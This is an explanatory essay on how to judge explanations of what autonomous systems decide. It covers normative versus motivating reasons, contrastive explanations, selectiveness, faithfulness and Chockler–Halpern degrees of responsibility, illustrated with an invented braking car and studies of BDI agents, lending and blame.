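# Criteria for judging explanations of what autonomous systems decide

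## Explaining and justifying what an autonomous system did

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, care robots, drones and software agents that make purchases for a user. When such a system surprises or hurts somebody, people ask why it acted as it did, and an explanation is an answer to that question. Explanations can be short and useful, complete but unreadable, or plausible but false. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several criteria for judging them, and the criteria do not always favour the same explanation.

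A justification shows that the action was right, or at least permissible, which an explanation need not do. For example, "the brakes failed" explains a collision but doesn't justify it.

### How an autonomous system decides

Definitions of autonomy vary in breadth. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE that counts as autonomous any system able to make decisions itself in response to some input, with more or less human intervention. This includes programs that recommend whether to grant a loan, even though a bank clerk may overrule them. Questions about why a system *acted* apply more directly when it carries out its decisions without human review, and even such systems vary in their autonomy. On one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, the user of a less autonomous agent is an operator who does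 the long-term planning, while the user of a more autonomous one is a consultant to an agent that plans and acts on its own initiative for long periods.

Whatever its degree of autonomy, the system senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a design, applied to satellites, rescue robots and cruise control, in which a control system runs the fast loops between sensors and motors, and a separate program makes the high-level choices. The split is partly meant to make those choices easier to explain. An older approach puts both jobs into a single mathematical model (a hybrid automaton), from which it is difficult to extract a readable account of why the system chose what it did.

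The separate program is often a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. It also has a set of plans that determine what it does given its beliefs and goals. Because the program stores all of these explicitly, a record of them from the moment of a choice can be used to explain what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve.

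In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff sketches a self-driving car with three components. One handles sensing and continuous control, a set of rules covers common situations such as intersections, and a planner handles unusual ones. The planner gives first priority to avoiding harm to pedestrians, then damage to occupied vehicles, then damage to property. A single decision can involve all three components. For example, the sensing component detects an obstacle but decides against stopping because another car is close behind, so it invokes the rules. The rules decide against a lane change and invoke the planner, which chooses to slow down and hit the obstacle as the least bad option. Explaining why the car did not stop therefore involves several decisions, made by programs that work on different principles. Winikoff complains that research on explainable AI mostly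 deals with one component at a time.

Agents built around large language models are a recent addition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as pursuing goals that users often state in ordinary language, with tools such as a memory and a web browser that developers provide so that the agents can plan and act with much less human oversight. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps the older belief-desire-intention vocabulary onto them: beliefs correspond to the stored state of the world and the memory, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to active plans and tool calls. The mapping is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent's reasoning can be inspected. An engineer can read the code of a belief-desire-intention program to see how it gets from beliefs and goals to a plan, whereas in a language-model agent a neural network may take that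 step, and any reasons the model writes are another output of the network. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested driving models that write out their reasoning before they produce a path for the car, and found only a weak connection between the written reasoning and the driving.

### Three answers to "why did it do that?"

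Research on self-driving cars often uses a loose definition of explanation. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) adopts one in which an explanation is information presented intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. This covers a causal account of how the outcome arose, a statement of the system's own reasons, and a justification. It matters a good deal which of these a person receives, and philosophers of action have terms that distinguish them.

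A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent acted on it. A motivating reason is the consideration the agent acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce it because it will benefit a spouse's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit would be the minister's motivating reason, but it doesn't count in favour of the tax. For an honest minister, the reduction in obesity could be both the normative and the motivating reason.

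Explanations can also cite facts that belong to neither kind. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into thinking her unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity moves him to act, but it never happened, so the fact that he *believed* in it explains the killing. No normative reason favours the killing.

Machines can end up in Othello's position. Winikoff imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it did not stop before hitting a pedestrian. The system replies that a car was close behind and that it could not perform another manoeuvre. With further questions, the investigator learns that the pedestrian was carrying packages, that the image-processing software therefore failed to classify the pedestrian as human, and that the system gave priority to avoiding the cars behind and beside it. The packages and the misclassification are part of the causal explanation. But the system's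 own reasons were the car behind and the lack of an alternative. The misclassification was not one of its reasons, just as Othello's credulity was not one of his. A justification would have to show that not stopping was right or permissible, which looks hard to do with a person in the road, however sensible the choice was given what the software had registered.

Normative reasons compete, so citing one is not enough to justify an action. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to, and whether one ought to tell it depends on how the two weigh up. Philosophers also disagree about which facts count. In a case of Judith Thomson's, flipping a light switch at home will, by a freak coincidence, burn a neighbour. Given all the facts, one ought to leave the switch alone, but given what anyone could have known, flipping it seems fine. The case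 of the car that failed to recognise the pedestrian is similar, at least if nobody could have foreseen the error, which is doubtful because people carry packages every day. Dennis and colleagues use the standard of what the agent believes. Their method checks, across every combination of inputs, that the decision-making program never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. It does not guarantee that the option is in fact safe.

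Machines may not have motivating reasons at all. One can use the phrase in a thin sense, for whatever information plays the part in producing an output that a consideration plays in a human choice. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, objects that a motivating reason involves taking something to favour the action, that nothing in a black-box model could ground such an attitude, and that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on these systems too much. On this view, causal explanations fit them better. The objection is strongest against opaque classifiers, which are Graff's target. Where a program selects its action by checking explicit conditions, the thin sense seems harmless enough, provided nobody takes it to imply an inner life.

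Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, makes a related distinction between two abilities that engineers might build into a system. A system has explainable agency if it can provide, on request, the reasons for its activities. It has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, including laws, informal customs and moral tenets. A system can have either ability without the other. For example, one car might accurately report that it cut into a queue to save forty seconds, while another might obey every rule of the road but be unable to explain its actions.

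Langley calls the combination justified agency: the system follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms. Langley's example is a driver who rushes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, speeding, running red lights and even driving on a sidewalk, but still taking care not to hit other cars. Afterwards the driver explains that the friend's life seemed to be in danger and that this took priority over courtesy and traffic law. The driver's reason for driving this way is also the defence of it. Langley hypothesizes that a system with the two separate abilities would have justified agency without extra machinery, since programmers could encode norms much as they encode goals, and the mechanism that reports goals would report norms too. To test this, Langley proposes building each ability into an existing system, merging them, and examining whether the answers are acceptable.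 Langley concedes that norms may turn out to differ from goals in ways that undermine the result. Even if the hypothesis holds, the system can justify its actions only by the norms of its society. Whether those norms are good, and whether one should have outranked another, are questions about normative reasons that accurate reporting cannot settle.

### What the asker wants to know

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", where "that" is an alternative called the foil. Winikoff, drawing on social-science research of the kind that Tim Miller surveyed for AI researchers, reports that people tend to ask for contrastive explanations even when they don't state the foil.

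The right answer to "why did the system do X rather than Y?" depends on Y, which is called the foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses the example of an agent that wants coffee and can get it from an office, a kitchen or a shop. The paper builds explanations from the agent's desires, its beliefs and its valuings, which are preferences among the options. If someone asks why the agent went to the shop rather than the office, the answer is that Ann was not in her office, so the agent could not get coffee there. If they ask why it went to the shop rather than the kitchen, Ann's absence is irrelevant, and the answer might be that the agent prefers the shop's coffee. Foils also give engineers more to build. A system can answer "why did you do X?" by looking up what led to X, but to answer "why did you not do Y?" it needs a record of how it might have come to choose Y, or a way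 to work that out afterwards.

People also want explanations for different purposes. An engineer wants to correct a fault. For example, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York notes that developers may be unable to fix a misclassification until they know why it occurred. A person living with a care robot wants to know how far to trust it, and Winfield and colleagues think that simple answers to "why did you do that?" would help such a person predict what it will do next. Safety certifiers want to judge the system before anything goes wrong, and accident investigators want to judge it afterwards. Lawyers want to assign liability, for which they may need the investigators' findings and evidence about how the manufacturer runs its business. Others are simply curious. A questionnaire in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) listed, among the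 motives for wanting an explanation from a self-driving car, that its actions were surprising and the asker wanted to know what they had missed.

An explanation that serves one person can be useless to another, so it makes little sense to call one good without saying for whom. Yet *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of the field, found that only 67 of 135 papers specified the intended audience. The IEEE draft uses one definition of transparency for everyone, which requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the decision, and in a form that is meaningful to the person receiving it. A single explanation may not be able to meet all three requirements.

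### A driving example

In a simple, invented example, a car's program ranks three manoeuvres, with carrying on first, changing lane second and braking hard last. It selects the highest-ranked manoeuvre that no rule bars. One rule bars carrying on if at least two of the car's three detectors (a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light) indicate an obstacle ahead. Another bars changing lane if a cyclist is alongside. No rule bars braking hard, and the program does not calculate which manoeuvre is safest.

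In this case, all three detectors report an obstacle, a cyclist is alongside, and the car brakes hard. Detectors can be wrong, so there may be nothing in the road.

A passenger asks why the car braked. Here are four candidate explanations:

1. The camera answer: "The camera reported an obstacle."
2. The cyclist answer: "A cyclist was alongside."
3. The full answer: "At least two detectors reported an obstacle, which ruled out carrying on, and a cyclist was alongside, which ruled out changing lane, so only braking hard was left."
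4. The safety answer: "Braking hard is the safest thing to do when there may be something in the road."

Five criteria help in choosing among explanations of what an autonomous system did. Selectiveness is how well an explanation gives only the few causes or reasons the asker needs. Responsibility grades each cause, from 0 to 1, by how close the outcome came to depending on it alone. Constrictiveness has no settled definition, but here it means how far the stated reasons rule out alternatives to what the system did. An explanation justifies an action if the reasons it cites actually make the action right or permissible. Faithfulness is how well the reasons a system states match what actually produced its action.

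## Selectiveness and the reasons left out

Any event has far more causes than a listener wants to hear. The car in the driving example braked hard because of the obstacle reports and the cyclist, but also because it had working brakes, because an engineer had written a rule about cyclists, and because the passenger wanted to go somewhere. A complete account would run to pages and leave the passenger to find the useful part. The case for selectiveness is that the explainer should pick out that part for the passenger.

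### How people choose among causes

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) reviewed more than 250 social science publications to find out how people explain things to each other, because most AI researchers seemed to rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. One of them, by the psychologist Denis Hilton, maps the causes in a story about a fatal car accident. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the map has over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. People who explain the accident mention only a few of them.

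Miller draws four main findings from this literature. People want contrastive explanations. They select one or two causes as the explanation, and cognitive biases influence which ones they select. They care more about causes than about probabilities. For example, a student who asks why they got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50%. Finally, they treat explanation as a social exchange, in which the explainer adapts the answer to what the other person already seems to believe.

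The foil largely determines which causes a contrastive explanation should include. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. An explanation of why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle should cite the eight legs, since beetles have six. An explanation of why it labelled a picture a fly rather than a beetle should leave out the legs, which are the same, and cite the number of eyes. Neither explanation requires a full definition of a spider or a fly. This appeals to engineers because they can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing every cause of what happened.

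An explanation that addresses the wrong foil is not much use. "Because she was hot" is a good explanation of why Elizabeth opened the door if the asker expected her to leave it closed, but not if the asker expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain either action.

Some philosophers deny that every request for an explanation has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think that people sometimes want to know only how a fact came about, usually out of curiosity, and that the answer should then trace an unbroken chain of causes. An accident investigator might want the same thing for professional reasons. The case for selectiveness is therefore stronger for the passenger than for the investigator.

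Even with a foil, several causes may remain, and Miller lists other criteria people use to choose among them. One is abnormality. Faulty seals and atmospheric oxygen both caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode, but people cite the seals because every shuttle launches into oxygen and most have sound seals. Another is intention. In one experiment, participants rated explanations of an accident on an icy road, where the water had come from a storm, someone's carelessness or someone deliberately spraying the road. They rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst.

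People also favour necessary causes. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. The temperature explains the long wings better than the beetle's mutation does, because the other mutation would have had the same effect. People also favour causes that were sufficient by themselves, would still have produced the effect in somewhat different conditions, or bear a large share of the responsibility, which researchers have defined mathematically.

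People usually prefer to explain an action by its goal rather than its preconditions. For example, they would say Fred went to the restaurant because he was hungry, not because he had money in his pocket. Preconditions matter more when something prevented the action, as when Fred wanted a coffee but could not afford one. This applies to many questions about autonomous systems, since people often ask why a system did *not* do something.

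These grounds help when the passenger asks why the car braked and gives no foil. Miller suggests reading such a question as "rather than the normal case?", and a car normally keeps going. That favours mentioning the obstacle, which is also the more abnormal event, at least in a city full of cyclists.

Most of this evidence comes from people explaining human behaviour and everyday events to other people. Miller cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them. Their argument is plausible for a car or a robot, but it needs testing on explanations that machines produce.

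### What the asker knows and wants to do

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, hold that the asker's situation determines whether a reason counts as an explanation at all. As an example, they give five possible answers to the question of why a certain car is red, and describe a situation that suits each.

| Answer | Situation |
|---|---|
| It reflects light with wavelengths of about 625–740 nm. | A physics class is watching cars go by. |
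| Someone painted it red. | Police were searching for a blue car, and the car with the right number plate turns out to be red. |
| No one painted it blue. | A workshop has an order to turn red cars blue. |
| Red is the owner's favourite colour. | A dealership is selling a red version of a model that is usually blue. |
| The dealer had only red cars. | People are discussing the new car of someone who usually prefers other colours. |

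All five can be reasons why the car is red. Besold and Uckelman count a reason as an explanation only if it is at least roughly true, is relevant to the purpose of the question, and enables the hearer to act in a more informed way. The wavelength answer fails for someone who has no concept of a wavelength, because they can't do anything with it. A bank that tells an applicant "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" has given a reason for the refusal, but that reason, like a parent's "because I said so", gives no insight into how the refusal came about. Acting in a more informed way includes making new predictions and understanding other things better, so the requirement does not exclude people who are merely curious.

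They conclude that no answer is guaranteed to work for everyone, which seems right. They also conclude that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because what a person knows is private. This is too strong, since teachers regularly find out whether a pupil has understood something by seeing what the pupil can now do. One could test the cyclist answer the same way, by asking the passenger what the car would have done without the cyclist there. A passenger who understood the answer should say that the car would have changed lane.

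### Computing the answer to "why X instead of F?"

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff turns these ideas into a procedure for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. The agent's plans form a tree, with a goal such as getting coffee at the top, smaller goals below it and actions at the ends of the branches. At some points the agent must follow every branch, and at others it chooses one. The branches it chooses between can have conditions. For example, the agent can get coffee from Ann's office only if Ann is in.

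An earlier version of the method answers "why did you do X?" by collecting three kinds of factor:

1. Desires are the goals above X in the tree. The method skips goals that only mark a choice, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee".
2. Beliefs include the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, except those that an earlier step in the plan brought about. They also include the conditions on X and on the goals above it, and the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
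3. Valuings are preferences for the chosen option over others that were available.

Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card and gets coffee from the kitchen. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had money for the coffee shop, but Ann was out. Asked why it fetched its own card, it gives six factors: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

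If the asker adds "instead of a colleague's card", the method treats the foil as a filter on these factors:

1. It drops any desire that lies above both X and the foil. The agent would have wanted kitchen coffee whichever card it used.
2. It keeps the preconditions of X but drops those of earlier actions. By asking about X, the asker implies that nothing before it was surprising.
3. It drops the conditions on goals that X and the foil share, such as the availability of a staff card.
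4. It finds the point in the tree where the agent chose between X and the foil. It keeps the failed conditions and preferences that belong to this choice, or to later choices on the way to X, and drops those from choices higher up. This removes Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee.

The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. If the agent considers its options in a fixed order, the method also drops the conditions of any options that come before the foil. If the asker doesn't state a foil, the method combines the answers for every valid foil. A valid foil is an action the agent did not take that would have started a different branch at a choice where the agent took the branch starting with X.

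The car in the driving example also considers its options in a fixed order. If the passenger asks why it braked rather than changed lane, the method drops the obstacle, which concerns an earlier option, and selects the cyclist. If the passenger asks why it braked rather than carried on, Lipton's test selects the obstacle, because the cyclist would have been there in either case. Winikoff's rule, applied literally, keeps both, because it retains the conditions of every option from the foil down to the action taken, and without the cyclist the car would have changed lane. The two answers fit different readings of the question. A passenger who wonders why the car didn't keep going needs only the obstacle, while one who wonders how it ended up braking also needs the cyclist. If the passenger gives no foil, the method returns both, which is the full answer.

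Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the lengths of the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. A contrastive explanation can never be longer than the full one. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length, however long the full one became. The method also shortened explanations substantially for two existing examples, a lift controller and a logistics program. Random trees are only a rough guide to real agents, though Winikoff based their size and shape on the plans of a pancake-making robot from earlier research.

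### Testing the answers on people

Shorter explanations are not necessarily better, so Winikoff also surveyed 161 people through Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. He excluded 30 who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers to two measures of trust were inconsistent, which left 104. Each participant was randomly assigned to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Participants read about the pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each, and rated their trust in the systems and whether each had done the right thing. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six situations.

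Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Those who received contrastive explanations did not rate them significantly higher for quality or level of detail than the other group rated the full ones, but they trusted both systems more. On a five-point scale, their median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with medians between 3 and 3.2 in the group given full explanations. They were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in two situations and felt they understood it better in one, although one result at p = 0.04 among six tests is weak evidence.

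People preferred the full explanation in two situations. In one, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was "because I have a spatula", which explains why the robot did not toss the pancake in the air but leaves out that the first side was cooked. Winikoff suspects that participants had not been thinking about tossing. In the other, a drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but heads for a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that the drone was heading for the station instead of charging because it was not at the station. The full explanation mentioned the low battery, which most people would surely want to know about. In both cases the method seems to have contrasted the action with the wrong foil, and Winikoff recommends letting users state their own.

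Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than giving no explanation, and the medians without an explanation (3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone) were slightly above those for full explanations. In the spatula and charging situations, people who had read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Yet participants who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the full one in these two situations. Winikoff speculates that explanations which are too long or complex reduce trust. If so, the main advantage of contrastive explanations may be that they reduce it less.

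The full explanations might also have done better if they had been better written. According to one, the robot took out the ingredients because it had not collected the ingredients, had not collected everything it needed, and wanted to collect everything it needed. In two of the drone situations, the full explanation cites the task of guiding a rescuer, although the request was to deliver supplies. Trust is also an awkward measure, because more trust is desirable only if the system deserves it.

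Other research favours completeness more. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) gave each of 698 people one of six scenarios in which an AI system made a decision or prediction about somebody, and asked them to rank six explanations of it. Overall, people ranked the complete explanation, which covered all the relevant features, first for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness and trust. Contrastive explanations did better where the foil was easy to guess. When a driving app predicted that a journey would take 20 minutes longer than usual, an explanation that contrasted last night's heavy snow with normal conditions did about as well as the complete one. When a bank refused a loan, people most liked an explanation of what would have got it approved and a comparison with a successful applicant.

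Miller describes a study by Kulesza and colleagues with a similar result. They gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in correctness and completeness, and concluded that completeness mattered more for helping people understand the recommender. Explanations that were correct but incomplete were the least popular and prompted more requests for clarification. The researchers advised designers to make explanations complete but also to avoid overwhelming people, although these two aims conflict.

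"Complete" in these studies means covering the features that went into one decision, a much narrower scope than the 30 causes in Hilton's car accident example. The evidence supports leaving out most of the causal history, but it gives much less support to cutting a short list down to one item unless the explainer knows which foil the asker has in mind.

### The consideration in dispute

Selecting a reason helps a justification by making the contested consideration easy to see, though it does not show that the action was right. A passenger who asks why the car did not change lane learns that the cyclist was the reason. The passenger can accept this, or object that there was plenty of room and the rule is too strict. The full answer contains the same fact, but the passenger has to pick it out from the rest.

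*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that finds the consideration in dispute by imposing the foil, the outcome the user asks about instead of the actual one. Its agent schedules hospital nurses under 20 policies, 18 of which record individual nurses' preferences, and incurs penalty points for each policy it breaks. If a user asks why Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February, the program makes the schedule again with Howard on that shift and reports which policies the new schedule violates. Here, Yanni, who prefers days, would have to work that night. Howard can now dispute a specific reason, and might start by asking for a preference to be recorded, since the agent has none for Howard.

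The selection was partly arbitrary, however. The search for the best new schedule took too long, so the program stopped it after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found. The explanation could easily have named another nurse instead of Yanni. The program added a note that other schedules might violate different policies. When Merhout and Inclezan showed the explanation to 12 people, five wanted more information, and one thought it should give all the reasons instead of the note.

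### Who decides what to leave out

Leaving reasons out of an explanation can mislead people, either by accident when the selection is arbitrary or deliberately when it is self-interested. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines this problem in lending. US credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, in practice no more than four. Counterfactual explanations, a newer approach, identify the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning $5,000 more. Both approaches leave out most of the lender's model and give the lender much freedom over what to include. An explanation that selects what the applicant could most easily change may hide that the decision depended largely on race. It may also persuade applicants that the outcome was under their control when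 it was not.

An explanation can be selective without any intention to deceive. To find the smallest change that would have led to approval, a lender has to compare dollars of income with years of employment. One lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor's might make it $10,000, so the two could explain the same refusal differently. A lender can also select in its own interest. Loans come at different interest rates, so the lender must decide which loan the explanation should help the applicant get, and it can choose the most profitable one.

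The driving example has the same weakness. Suppose the manufacturer makes the car interpret every "why did you brake?" as "why didn't you change lane?" Passengers would get true explanations about cyclists but hear nothing about the detectors. If the detectors kept reporting obstacles on an empty road, the explanations would help conceal the fault.

People who receive an explanation may not notice what it leaves out. In the study by Ahn and colleagues, 135 people justified their rankings by pointing to particular features, and they tended to favour explanations that cited features they already thought important, such as income for a loan. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win a person's trust, but a lender could use such an explanation to hide its real reasons.

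Language models may have no explicit rule for selecting reasons. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) looked at answers that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave to 200 instructions. At least two of three raters found an explanation in 137 of the answers, and in 79 of these they found a list of contributing factors. The paper treats such lists as selective, in the way that people are selective when they blame beef's effect on the climate on methane and don't mention deforestation. It suggests that models pick up such habits from human writing. If so, nobody chose what to leave out, and there is no stated method that an outsider could check.

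The natural reply to the objection is to let the asker choose the foil. This works well for the car. A passenger who suspects the detectors can ask why the car did not carry on, and the answer will include the obstacle reports. For loans, Barocas and colleagues discuss letting applicants choose the interest rate they are aiming for, offering them several different explanations, or giving them an interactive tool to try out changes. They doubt that firms will allow much of this, because somebody with enough answers could reconstruct the model.

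Choosing the foil also helps less with loans than with the car. In the car's program, a single rule blocks each rejected option. For a rejected loan applicant, the obvious foil is approval, but any of several changes might have secured it, and the lender still decides which to mention. The applicant would learn more by using another person as the foil and asking, "Why did you refuse me when you approved somebody with the same income and debts?" If race was the only difference between them, an honest answer would have to mention it. But applicants rarely know of such a person, and lenders can't freely share other customers' files.

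Barocas and colleagues therefore propose some protections that do not depend on the asker. At a minimum, decision makers should disclose how they generate explanations. Lawmakers could also consider giving decision makers fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act in the other person's best interests, as lawyers must for their clients. In the driving example, the manufacturer could easily disclose that the car always explains why it did not change lane, and passengers would then know to ask separately about the obstacle.

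## Responsibility and the causes that count most

One of Miller's grounds for choosing among causes is how much responsibility each one bears. "Responsibility" can mean how much a cause contributed to an outcome or that somebody must answer for the outcome, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Suppose that in the driving example the car behind hits the braking car and injures the passenger. The cyclist contributed a great deal, since the car would have changed lane if nobody had been riding there. But the cyclist did nothing wrong, and nobody would expect the cyclist to answer for the injury.

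### Four senses of the word

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Each of them applies to somebody or something in the collision:

1. Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome. Events and objects can have it as well as people. The cyclist, the detectors and the engineer who wrote the rule about cyclists all have it.
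2. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that go with a role. Detecting obstacles is the camera's task, and the engineers may have a duty to test it.
3. Legal liability means being open to punishment or to a claim for compensation. The manufacturer might be liable if the detectors reported an obstacle on an empty road.
4. Moral responsibility has two parts. An outcome is attributable to someone who caused it voluntarily and could have foreseen it. That person is also accountable, and so deserves resentment or blame, if they fell short of a moral duty or of the care people owe each other. An engineer who knew about false alarms and kept quiet might be accountable.

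On this account, people are liable or morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it, but causing it is not enough, which people easily forget. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises people investigating patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" at all, because readers associate it with blame.

Porter and colleagues also deny that AI systems can be legally or morally responsible. No legal system treats them as persons, and they cannot choose to act otherwise. An autonomous car can be a cause and have tasks, but any further responsibility must lie with people or institutions.

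Causal responsibility is all or nothing in Porter and colleagues' framework. A fact is a cause if it is a necessary member of some set of facts that were together enough for the outcome. The camera's report passes this test, because the camera, the radar and the cyclist were together enough to make the car brake, and the radar and the cyclist alone would not have been. The cyclist also passes. Porter and colleagues chose this approach partly to avoid arguments about which cause is the most important, but anyone giving a short explanation still has to choose which causes to mention.

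### Degree of responsibility

The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, point out that this test fails in a lopsided election. If a candidate wins 11–0, changing any one vote makes no difference, so the test implies that no vote caused the victory. An earlier definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl avoids this by testing each vote with some of the others changed. If five other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and changing the vote being tested would have changed the winner, so each of the 11 votes counts as a cause.

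Chockler and Halpern count the changes. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on that cause alone. The changes must leave the outcome in place as long as the cause itself stays as it was. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, N is 5 and each vote scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so N is 0 and the vote scores 1. These scores are not shares of anything, since six different voters score 1 in the 6–5 election.

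The car in the driving example brakes hard if a cyclist is alongside and at least two detectors report an obstacle. Without the cyclist, and with everything else the same, it would have changed lane, so the cyclist scores 1. Without the camera's report it would still have braked, because the radar and the lidar both reported an obstacle. If one of those two had not reported it, the camera's report would have been decisive. N is therefore 1, and the camera scores 1/2, as do the radar and the lidar.

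This ranking favours the cyclist answer over the camera answer, even for a passenger who wonders why the car didn't carry on. The measure can handle this if the explainer changes the outcome to fit the foil:

| Fact | Score for "braked hard" | Score for "did not carry on" | Score for "did not change lane" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist was alongside | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The camera reported an obstacle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
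| At least two detectors reported an obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The detectors score 0 in the last column because without their reports the car would have carried on, and still would not have changed lane. The top cause depends on which question the passenger is asking, which the measure can't determine.

The last row also shows that the score depends on how the explainer divides up the facts. Each detector scores 1/2, but "at least two detectors" scores 1. Chockler and Halpern have a similar example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. In a model that records only who threw, each of them scores 1/2. In a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy scores 0 and Suzy scores 1. Suzy's score drops to 1/2 if the modeller excludes the possibility of Billy missing because he never misses. A manufacturer that writes the model for its own car would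 therefore have some control over which cause scores highest.

Many causes also get the same score. The car would not have braked without working brakes or the rule about cyclists, so these score 1 too if the model includes them. We need another criterion, such as abnormality, to distinguish them from the cyclist.

A high score does not mean that a cause was a strong reason for the action. If only the camera and the radar had reported an obstacle, each would have scored 1. If the car had five detectors and all five reported an obstacle, with the threshold still at two, each would have scored only 1/4, even though five reports are much better evidence than two.

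The basic measure also doesn't account for the size of each cause. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so by their definition both people score 1 (the paper gives 1/2, apparently by mistake), although the first seems more responsible. They suggest giving each cause a weight and dividing it by the sum of that weight and the weight of the other changes needed. This doesn't change the scores in their example, because no other changes are needed. If either load alone had been enough to break the porch, the scores would be 0.9 and 0.1.

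The measure seems better suited to engineering than to answering passengers. Chockler and Halpern propose it as a gauge of fault tolerance, since a component that scores 1 has no backup. The car would still have decided to brake if one detector had failed, but not if it had been mistaken about the cyclist. A later version of the measure gives the same scores in the driving example. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, apply it to plans that several agents carry out together, such as upgrading a highway. They suggest using it to decide which agents to investigate first or leave out of the next plan. If a plan needs ten tasks and nobody does any of them, each omission scores 1/10. This makes sense for planning repairs, because doing one task would not have saved the plan. It would be an odd measure of guilt, because a worker who skipped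 a task could lower their score by persuading the other nine to skip theirs.

### How people share out responsibility

*Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) reports the first test of the measure on people. Each of the 69 participants played a game in a team with three computer players. The players had to count the triangles in a complicated diagram, which participants saw for 12 seconds. After each of ten rounds, participants rated from 0 to 10 how responsible every player was for the team's win or loss. Three groups played under different rules. In the first, the team lost if the players' errors added up to more than six. In the second, it lost if the worst player was wrong by more than two. In the third, it won only if at least one player was exactly right.

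Suppose a team loses under the worst-player rule because John is wrong by four and Toby by three. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives John and Toby 1/2 each, or 5 on the scale, and the other two players 0. A simple counterfactual model gives everyone 0, because neither John nor Toby could have prevented the loss alone. A third model matches responsibility to the size of the error, so John gets 4 and Toby gets 3.

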